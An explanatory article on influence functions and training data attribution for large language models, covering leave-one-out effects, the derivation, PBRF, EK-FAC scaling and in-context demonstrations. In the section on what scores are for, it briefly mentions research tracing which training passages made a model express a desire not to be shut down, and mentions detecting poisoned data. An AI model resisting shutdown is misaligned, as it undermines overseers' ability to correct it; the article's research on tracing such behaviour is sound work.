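# Influence functions and gradient features in large language models, and why they do not carry over to examples in a prompt

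## How does learning from training data differ from learning from a prompt?

Training data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training data by scoring how much each example contributed to an output. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues first applied it at the scale of large language models in 2023.

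Language models can also learn from a prompt, the text they receive as input. When a user includes a few worked examples, the model often applies their pattern to a new case. As with training data, people want to know which examples affected the result. This is much easier to measure in a prompt than in training, but the standard tool for training data does not apply to examples in a prompt.

### Training changes the weights

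A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

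These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the stored numbers the model uses to calculate its output from its input. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities are good, checking them against the actual next word in existing text.

Suppose the text continues with "all". The loss measures how wrong the model was. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, which here is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.5. A model that gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

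The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, with one entry per weight. A positive entry means that raising the weight a little would raise the loss. A training step therefore moves each weight a short distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. According to course slides from Wellesley College, too high a rate makes the steps overshoot, while too low a rate makes training too slow.

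In the textbook example, the four probabilities come from raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The model exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get a probability. Suppose the model has only four adjustable weights, one added to each word's score. The gradient entry for each word is then its probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. This gives −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.056 to the score of "all" and subtracts 0.033, 0.015 and 0.008 from the other three. The weights keep this change after the text is gone, so on the next pass over the same text, the probability of "all" is 0.46 instead of 0.44 and the loss is 0.77 instead of 0.81.

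*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sums up the routine as guessing, checking and updating. Real training differs from the toy example mainly in scale. Each step averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts every weight in the network, and one widely used web corpus, C4, holds 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on human preferences between responses. Those stages change the weights too, so a "training example" may be a passage from a web page or a question with a good answer. Each example's contribution is mixed with all the others in the same weights, and the finished weights contain no record of how each example changed them.

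### A prompt leaves the weights alone

Here is a prompt for sorting film reviews:

> Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes. Label: negative
>
> Review: The two leads are a joy to watch. Label: positive
>
> Review: A script this lazy should have stayed in the drawer. Label: negative
>
> Review: I would happily sit through it again tonight. Label:

The three labelled reviews are demonstrations, worked examples placed in the prompt. The fourth is the query, the case whose output one wants to explain. In training data attribution, "query" likewise means any input, with its output, that one wants to trace back to the training data. As with "So long and thanks for", the model computes probabilities for the next word. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the prediction as the candidate answer with the highest probability given both the demonstrations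 and the query. If "positive" scores higher than "negative" after the fourth "Label:", the prediction is "positive".

Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought it to wide attention with GPT-3. The model received translation, question-answering and fill-in-the-blank tasks purely as text, with no gradient updates, and did well on many of them.

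The demonstrations change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output, but only for a single run. The prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and a model whose weights are not being changed is called frozen. If the user later submits the fourth review on its own, the first three do not affect the result.

Demonstrations also seem to serve a somewhat different purpose from training examples. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment on 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The experimenters replaced the correct label of each demonstration with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. Ordinary training on random labels would fail completely, but the change to the prompt barely hurt performance, which stayed well above that of the same models with no demonstrations.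 Performance dropped more, by up to 16 percentage points, when the experimenters swapped the input sentences for unrelated ones from a news corpus, and by about as much when they replaced the labels with random English words. According to Jurafsky and Martin, demonstrations help mainly by showing the task and the format of the output.

The labels in demonstrations can still matter, however. The same Stanford post mentions an artificial task in which GPT-3 had to match sports to animals and vegetables to sports. GPT-3 learned the pairing from the examples, since ordinary text would not have supplied it. Whether a demonstration's label matters, or only its layout, may therefore depend on the prompt. In-context learning is also sensitive to the selection and order of the demonstrations and the wording of the template, according to Dong and colleagues.

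### Leaving one example out

We can therefore attribute a model's output to its training examples or to the demonstrations in its prompt. In both cases, an example's effect is usually defined counterfactually, as how much the model's behaviour changes when that example is removed and everything else stays the same. This is called the leave-one-out effect.

For a training example, write θ for the weights after training on all the data, and θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training again without example *i*. The leave-one-out effect of *i* on a query *q* is

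(loss on *q* with weights θ₋ᵢ) − (loss on *q* with weights θ)

A positive value means that the example helped, because the model does worse on the query without it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats removal from the training set as the gold standard for attribution but describes exact computation as infeasible. Exact computation requires a separate training run for each example.

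Measuring the effect of individual training examples by retraining takes many runs, even in a small experiment. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured true leave-one-out effects to check a faster method. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and is tiny by current standards, on 1,024 sequences of text, and picked 50 of these to remove one at a time. Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, and the resulting variation can hide the effect of a single sequence. They therefore repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds and averaged the results. For each seed, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models with a different sequence missing from each, using the same starting weights and data order throughout. This took 2,550 training runs for 50 sequences. Covering all 1,024 would have taken more than 51,000.

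The definition for a demonstration has the same form. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the loss on the query when the prompt lacks demonstration *i*, minus the loss when the prompt is complete. Computing this requires no retraining, only running the frozen model once more without the demonstration.

The film reviews can illustrate this with invented numbers, assuming that "positive" is the correct label for the fourth. With all three demonstrations, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, a loss of 0.11. Without the second review, the probability falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51, so that review has an effect of about +0.4. Without the third review, the probability rises to 0.93, so that review has a slightly negative effect. Four runs of the model are enough to measure the effects of all three demonstrations. But the second review is the only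 positive one, so deleting it also removes the word "positive" from the prompt, and the score doesn't show whether the review's content or its label was responsible for the effect.

Nguyen and Wong (2023) point out in *In-context Example Selection with Influences* that "training" a model on a set of demonstrations means prompting it with them. Methods that would otherwise require hundreds of thousands of training runs then only require running a trained model, without access to its weights. Results also vary less by chance, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical differences.

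Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness in both settings. If two examples are near copies, deleting either one changes little, because the other remains and has nearly the same effect. Each therefore scores close to zero, although deleting both might change the output a good deal. Sindlinger and colleagues list such missed group effects, along with sensitivity to the randomness of training, among the reasons why researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target. It is still the natural place to start, because influence functions are designed to estimate it.

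### What the scores are for

The oldest practical reason for wanting attribution scores is to find bad data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that much training data comes from the web, with labels from rough rules or non-expert workers. Nobody can check it all by hand, but scores can direct attention to the examples most likely to be wrong. Prompts have the same problem when someone fills them with whatever labelled data is available. Another reason is to understand where a behaviour came from. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) looks for the training passages that made a model more likely to produce text expressing a desire not to be shut down. Li and colleagues add safety auditing and the detection of deliberately poisoned data, and Sindlinger and colleagues mention credit and payment for the people who own the rights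 to the data. With prompts, the most common aim is to choose better examples. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) cites findings that the choice and order of demonstrations change a language model's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Nguyen and Wong found a gap of up to 16.3% between prompts built from the most helpful and the most harmful examples.

### The puzzle

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers who study training data mostly rely on influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from the gradients of a model trained only once. *DETAIL* (2024) and *TICDA* both report that the influence formula cannot be applied as it stands to a demonstration in a prompt, because the formula follows an example's effect through the weights, and a demonstration never changes them. Demonstrations do resemble training examples in other ways, and *DETAIL*, an early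 attempt to bring influence functions to in-context learning, starts from the view that each one is a "training data point". It has an input and a correct output, it can help or harm, and one can remove it and measure the difference. A similar way to estimate that difference would be useful for long prompts, since measuring it directly takes one extra run per demonstration. That is little work for three film reviews, but Benihaddadene and colleagues study models that predict entries in a table from labelled rows in the context, where the demonstrations can number in the thousands.

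## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one training example?

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. An example is normally either in the training data or not, so there is no rate of change to calculate. The method therefore multiplies the example's loss by a number that can vary smoothly, calculates how fast the trained weights would change as that number changes, and uses this rate to extrapolate in a straight line to the point where the example is removed.

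### From outliers to neural networks

Statisticians first used such rates to measure how badly one odd observation could distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" for this purpose. Ronchetti's lecture slides, *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, define it as the change in the estimate when a small share ε of the data is moved onto a single value z, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For an average, this equals z minus the average. For example, the readings 2, 4 and 6 have an average of 4. A fourth reading of 10 lies 6 above that average and makes up a quarter of the new data, so the average rises by 1.5. A fourth reading of 1,000 would raise it by 249. The median would move from 4 to 5 in both cases, which is why statisticians call it robust.

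Dennis Cook and others then used the idea in regression, to see which observations a fitted line depended on. Their datasets were small; one study from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to a classifier with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images of handwritten digits, and then to neural networks, using numerical shortcuts that avoid building the largest matrix in the formula.

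### The derivation

Suppose there are n training examples, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the weights are θ. Training minimises the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Call the weights at the minimum θ̂. Now let example *i* count for slightly more, by adding ε times its loss:

R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original problem. Setting it to −1/n cancels the example's own term, which amounts to removing it. The minimum moves as ε changes, so write it as θ̂(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

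∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side never changes and its derivative with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that derivative is

H × (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. Solving for the rate gives the influence of the example on the weights:

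dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Removal corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the weights without example *i*, θ₋ᵢ, are approximately

θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

The last step carries this change over to the query *q*. By the chain rule, a small change in the weights alters the query's loss by the query's gradient times that change:

L(q, θ₋ᵢ) − L(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

The left side is the leave-one-out effect, and everything on the right comes from a model trained only once. (The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.)

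The gradient on the right, ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), measures how sensitive the example's loss still is to small changes in the trained weights. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero and so has almost no influence, while an outlier or a wrongly labelled example has a large gradient. The query's gradient identifies the weights that matter for that query. An example can change the weights a lot without affecting the query if the query doesn't depend on the weights that changed.

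The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients in the formula. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, moving the weights would soon raise the loss on the other examples, so one example cannot shift the weights far. In nearly flat directions, the same gradient has a large effect. Koh and Liang tested whether this factor mattered using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed helpful, and every image with the other label seemed harmful. With it, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful.

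Multiplying the query's gradient by H⁻¹ first saves computation, because the same result can then be multiplied by each training gradient. Scoring another example takes little more computation than finding its gradient. The first product, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, takes the most computation, and large models need approximations of it.

### Which sign means "helpful"

The formula above has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect, so a positive score means that the example helped. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang report the effect of making an example count for more, which puts a minus sign in front and makes helpful examples negative. Sindlinger and colleagues make it count for less, which removes the minus sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips Koh and Liang's sign, so it also gives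 helpful examples positive scores.

 

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) keeps the minus sign but allows any quantity in place of the query's loss, so the meaning of a positive influence depends on the quantity chosen. A positive influence means the training example is helpful if the quantity is the score of the correct answer, but harmful if it is the loss. All scores below are positive for helpful examples.

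### A worked regression

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts y as θx. If we fit it by squared error to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), the best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 8/6 ≈ 1.333. At x = 1 the model predicts 1.333, far below the third point's y value of 3.

How would θ change without that point? The loss on a point is (y − θx)², and its gradient is −2x(y − θx), which for the third point is −2 × 1.667 = −3.333. The second derivative is 2x², so the three points contribute 2, 8 and 2, and the average, H, is 4. The estimated change is therefore

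(1/3) × (−3.333) / 4 = −0.278

The two remaining points lie exactly on the line y = x, so refitting gives θ = 1, an actual change of −0.333. The prediction at x = 2 starts at 2.667. Its estimated drop is 0.556, and its actual drop is 0.667.

The estimate has the right sign but only five sixths of the right size, because H still includes the curvature of the removed point. The other two points contribute 2 + 8 = 10, and replacing 4 with a third of that, 3.333, makes the formula give the exact change, −0.333. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For least squares, Ronchetti's slides show that the exact effect of adding one point equals its influence function times correction factors that approach 1. If each of the three points appeared 100 times, removing one copy of (1, 3) would change θ by −0.002782, and the estimate would be −0.002778.

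The step from the weights to the query's loss can add its own error. Suppose the correct answer at x = 2 is 2. The loss there is 0.444 before the third point is removed and 0 after refitting, so the point was harmful, with a leave-one-out effect of −0.444. The influence estimate is the query's gradient, 2.667, times the estimated weight change, −0.278, which gives −0.741. This has the right sign, but it would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The estimate overshoots because it assumes the loss falls in a straight line, while the real loss levels off as it nears zero.

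### What Koh and Liang found

The digit classifier's training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence.

Koh and Liang also used the scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. In one case, they trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a child. But the four remaining children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence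 on the prediction for one misjudged child as the next most influential patients.

Another test used a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, with 10% of the labels flipped. Checking the emails in order of self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss, repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

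The derivation starts from a gradient of zero, so it requires the training loss to be at a minimum. Developers usually stop training a neural network before that point, to save computation or keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. Koh and Liang's small network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

The curvature must also be positive in every direction. Otherwise H may have no inverse, or the formula may move the weights towards a higher loss. A network with more weights than training examples typically has many equally good settings, joined by directions along which the loss does not change, so there is no single place where the weights would end up. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the original formula as undefined under these conditions.

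Finally, the change must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Removing a large group of examples is not a small change. Even removing one example out of millions, which seems small enough, may not meet this condition in a deep network, because the curvature can change quickly as the weights move.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction, 0.001 in another and −0.005 in a third. With λ = 0.01, these become 100.01, 0.011 and 0.005. The steep direction hardly changes, and the negative curvature becomes positive. In the flat direction, the inverse now multiplies a gradient by about 91 instead of 1,000. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 on their unconverged network, which had 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential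 training images, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

However, damping can make the estimate less accurate, because it is mathematically the same as adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their trained values. In the regression, which needs no damping, λ = 1 would raise the curvature from 4 to 5 and shrink the estimate from −0.278 to −0.222, further from the true −0.333.

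### Poor agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang's result on one small network did not show whether the method would work on others. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested it on a range of networks and found that it often did not. They started with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the ranking of training examples by estimated influence had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from retraining, compared with 0.51 without weight decay. Because the Hessian was exact in both cases, errors in approximating it cannot explain the drop. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56.

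The estimates were mostly less accurate for larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. But some fairly deep networks trained on small colour photographs scored above 0.6, even without weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

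Basu and colleagues also doubted that retraining was a reliable check on the estimates. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes over all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image. A low correlation could therefore mean that the estimate was wrong, or that the change in loss after retraining came from something other than the missing image.

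### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to separate these possibilities. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights and may settle in a different minimum, while the formula looks only at the surroundings of the current one.
- Damping holds the weights near their trained values, and retraining does not.
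- When the original training stopped early, retraining from its weights also trains the model for longer, and this alone changes its predictions.
- The formula follows a straight line instead of the true curve.
- Software computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the mismatch in models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, most of it came from the starting point, the damping and the extra training, which make the quantity an influence function estimates different from the one it was compared with. The straight line and the approximate computation contributed much less, usually by a factor of ten or more.

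They named the quantity that the estimates do match the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write θˢ for the weights at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF for removing example *i* is the set of weights θ that minimises the sum of

- the average difference between the predictions with θ and those with θˢ, over all the training examples
- minus (1/n) × the loss on example *i*
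- (λ/2) × the squared distance between θ and θˢ

The minus sign on the loss rewards the model for getting worse at the example, while the other two terms keep everything else nearly as it was. The difference between predictions is a Bregman divergence. For predictions u and v, it is

D(u, v) = L(u) − L(v) − ∇L(v)ᵀ(u − v)

This measures how far the loss at u lies above the tangent to the loss curve at v. For squared error, this gap is the squared difference between the two predictions. For a language model's usual loss, minimising the gap has the same effect as training on the old model's own probabilities instead of the real next words.

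Without the middle term, θˢ minimizes the objective, because both penalties are zero there. The PBRF therefore makes sense even for a model that never reached a minimum. The matching influence formula replaces H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian G, which measures curvature as if the model's outputs changed linearly with its weights. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. The estimate that uses this inverse is the exact first derivative of the PBRF.

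In the regression, the PBRF without damping gives a change in θ of −0.333, the same as refitting, because the model is linear and is at its minimum. With λ = 1, the PBRF gives −0.256 and the damped influence estimate is −0.222, which is closer to the PBRF than to the −0.333 from refitting.

The difference is much larger with neural networks. Bae and colleagues removed training images of handwritten digits one at a time and compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three other measures of it. The table gives the correlations.

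| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 images per network, so the individual figures are rough. The match with the PBRF was also weaker for some networks when they compared rankings instead of sizes (0.52 for LeNet). But the gap between the last column and the other two is too wide to be sampling error.

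The PBRF has since become a common reference point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a classical answer to the original formula's poor performance. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining the model.

The PBRF's usefulness depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples does not require the exact result of retraining. They also regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, which arguably makes influence estimates more useful than retraining where that effect is large. This is a fair reason to use the scores to choose which examples to inspect. It does not support the stronger claim that the model would have behaved differently had it never seen a given document, because the PBRF describes only a small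 adjustment to the finished model.

Early in training, an example may have helped the model learn a skill that later learning built on. A small change to the finished weights would not undo that. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their influence estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits inside a model and large-scale reorganisations of how it represents information. They check their estimates against the PBRF, but leave open how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they want to understand.

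### Retraining as a random draw

The result of one retraining run depends partly on chance, so Li and colleagues averaged over 50 random seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that averaging is not enough. They view each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models determined by the dataset, and think attribution should predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

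A training example can matter without shifting the average prediction much. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point moved the average prediction the most. Removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A conventional score would rank the second point low, although the model's reliability depended on it.

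This view may also explain the poor correlations with retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very slightly, while individual runs vary widely, so detecting the shift takes many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out effect is noisy, and that a low correlation does not show that influence functions cannot estimate it. Their explanation fits the ImageNet result better than the iris result, because Basu and colleagues retrained the iris network from the same trained weights, on all the data at every step, and still found a correlation of only 0.51 without weight decay.

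Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence formula without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. They start from unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation because it follows an example's effect through every step of training. At each step, the curvature shrinks the accumulated effect, and the example's gradient adds to it. In the regression, with a learning rate of 0.1 and θ already at 1.333, each step multiplies the accumulated effect by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and adds 0.1 × (−3.333) = −0.333. Starting from zero, the total goes to −0.333, then −0.533, then −0.653, and eventually settles at −0.833. A third of that is −0.278, which equals the influence estimate.

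They prove that the same thing holds in general when training settles into a local minimum, apart from a possible remainder along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof also requires, among other conditions, that the learning rate falls in a suitable way, that training approaches the minimum fast enough, and that the removed example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, they expect the effect to grow without limit. In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

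The practical gain is limited for someone studying a single large language model. The influence formula can turn each trained model into an approximate draw from the distribution of models trained without the example, but measuring the width of that distribution still requires several trained models, and training even one is expensive.

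## How can it be computed for a model with billions of parameters?

An influence score is the product of the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient. In a large language model, two parts of this calculation take a great deal of computation. The inverse-Hessian-vector product involves a matrix far too large to store, and finding influential data requires a separate gradient for every candidate training example.

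A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which makes 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Because it is symmetric, only half the entries need to be stored, but at four bytes each they take up about 98 exabytes, the memory of roughly 700 million H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Inverting the matrix would take on the order of 10²⁹ multiplications.

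The gradient of one training example has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing it takes another 14 gigabytes. Ten million examples would need 140 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues point out that reading the gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they estimate at millions of dollars, and a simple search would have to repeat the computation for each query.

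### Solving by iteration

The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector v, the query's gradient. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing out the matrix, at a cost similar to that of computing a gradient. LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used, gets from this multiplication to the inverse by repetition. It starts with r₀ = v and then computes

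rⱼ = v + rⱼ₋₁ − α(G + λI) rⱼ₋₁

Here G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which the algorithm estimates from a new batch of training data at each step. The damping is λ, and α is a small number that keeps r from growing without limit. Once r stops changing, the last term equals v, so αr is the product (G + λI)⁻¹v.

In the regression example from the previous section, with the third point's gradient as v, α = 0.1 and no damping, αr takes the same series of values as in unrolled differentiation and converges to −0.833. The two match because LiSSA in effect repeats a training step with the weights and curvature held fixed.

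The iteration converges slowly in flat directions, where curvature is low, because α can be no larger than 1 divided by the highest curvature if the steepest direction is to stay stable. If the curvatures are 100 and 0.001 and λ is 0.01, the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 0.011% per step and takes about 42,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting size. Grosse and colleagues say that accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the iteration must start over for each new query. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision models with 300 million weights.

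Stopping too early leaves r close to a multiple of v, as if there were no Hessian in the formula. Something similar may have happened when Li, Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on two fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In 16 of 18 tests, LiSSA identified the relevant training data with an accuracy within one percentage point of a plain product of gradients. They attribute the poor results of influence functions in their tests partly to errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

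### Factoring the curvature

Another approach replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) does this by ignoring the curvature between weights in different layers and simplifying the curvature within each layer.

A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights, each connecting one input to one output. For a single token, the gradient entry for a weight is the value of its input times the rate at which the loss changes with its output. The curvature entry for two weights is the average product of their gradient entries, so it involves two inputs, a and b, and two output rates, c and d. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output rates vary independently:

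average of (a × b × c × d) ≈ average of (a × b) × average of (c × d)

Two small matrices then replace the large one. Matrix A holds the average products for all pairs of inputs, and matrix S holds those for all pairs of output rates. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S, approximates the curvature of the whole layer. For these averages to match the Gauss–Newton Hessian, the output rates must be computed using next words sampled from the model's predictions, not the words that actually follow in the text.

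The savings are enormous. The table shows the sizes for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, which has 67 million weights.

| Description of the layer's curvature | Matrices | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 67 million × 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| K-FAC | 4,096 × 4,096 and 16,384 × 16,384 | 285 million | 1.1 gigabytes |
| EK-FAC | The same two, plus one number per weight | 352 million | 1.4 gigabytes |

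Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert their Kronecker product. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, written as a P × M matrix, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The small matrices are inverted once per model, and each query then needs only two matrix multiplications per layer.

The last row of the table is EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected form of K-FAC. Any symmetric matrix can be described by a set of perpendicular directions and a curvature along each. In K-FAC, each of the layer's 67 million curvatures must be the product of one of 4,096 numbers from A and one of 16,384 numbers from S. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared gradient in that direction. To apply the inverse, it rotates the query's gradient into these directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus λ, and rotates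 the result back.

This correction is useful for language models because a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The average square of that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens if their gradients are unrelated, and with the square of that number if they are identical. For a passage of 512 tokens, the curvature is 512 times larger in the identical case than in the unrelated one. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the unrelated case and directions related to topic to be closer to the identical one. They therefore compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure the curvatures from the complete sums.

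### Scoring only an adapter

The problem is much smaller when fine-tuning trains only a few weights. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

*DataInf* (2023) offers a formula for such adapters that needs no iteration. It inverts each training example's curvature separately, which is easy, and averages the inverses, whereas the correct calculation averages the curvature first and then inverts it. The results can differ. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 3 in some direction and λ is 1, the average squared gradient is 5 and the correct factor is 1/(5 + 1), or 0.17. DataInf averages 1/(1 + 1) and 1/(9 + 1) and gets 0.30.

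*DataInf* reports speeds orders of magnitude higher than earlier methods. The evidence for its accuracy comes partly from proxies, such as whether training examples from the query's own class get higher scores than others. The method covers only the data used to train the adapter, so it cannot trace a behaviour to the pretraining corpus.

### Reaching 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For the largest, even the factored matrices took up too much memory, so they split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the entries between blocks, which halves the storage for those matrices.

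EK-FAC made the inverse-Hessian-vector product fast to compute, but the training gradients still took a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues reduced this mainly by query batching. A training example's gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for many queries, provided that all the query gradients fit in memory together. They don't fit at full size, but after multiplication by the inverse curvature, each layer's query gradient was close to a matrix of rank 32, which can be stored as two thin matrices. For the layer in the table above, this takes 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Hundreds of queries could then be held in memory and share one pass over the training data. On the 52-billion-weight model, compression to rank 32 caused negligible error in the scores.

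The alternative was to compute fewer gradients. TF-IDF, an old technique from text search, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-ranked training sequences for a query and calculated influence only for those. This saves computation, but it biases the search towards passages that share words with the query. A passage that influenced the model by expressing a similar idea in different words would be filtered out before its influence was calculated.

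To compare the two approaches, they estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to search to find ten with influence as high as the filter's top ten. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million, or 500 times as many as the filter kept. They then searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

### How they checked the estimates

Retraining models of this size without individual sequences would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the small adjustment to the finished model that influence functions actually approximate. They began with small networks for regression and image classification, where they could compute the PBRF accurately. In each test, they measured the correlation between the estimated influence and the PBRF across 500 training examples,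 and averaged it over ten test examples.

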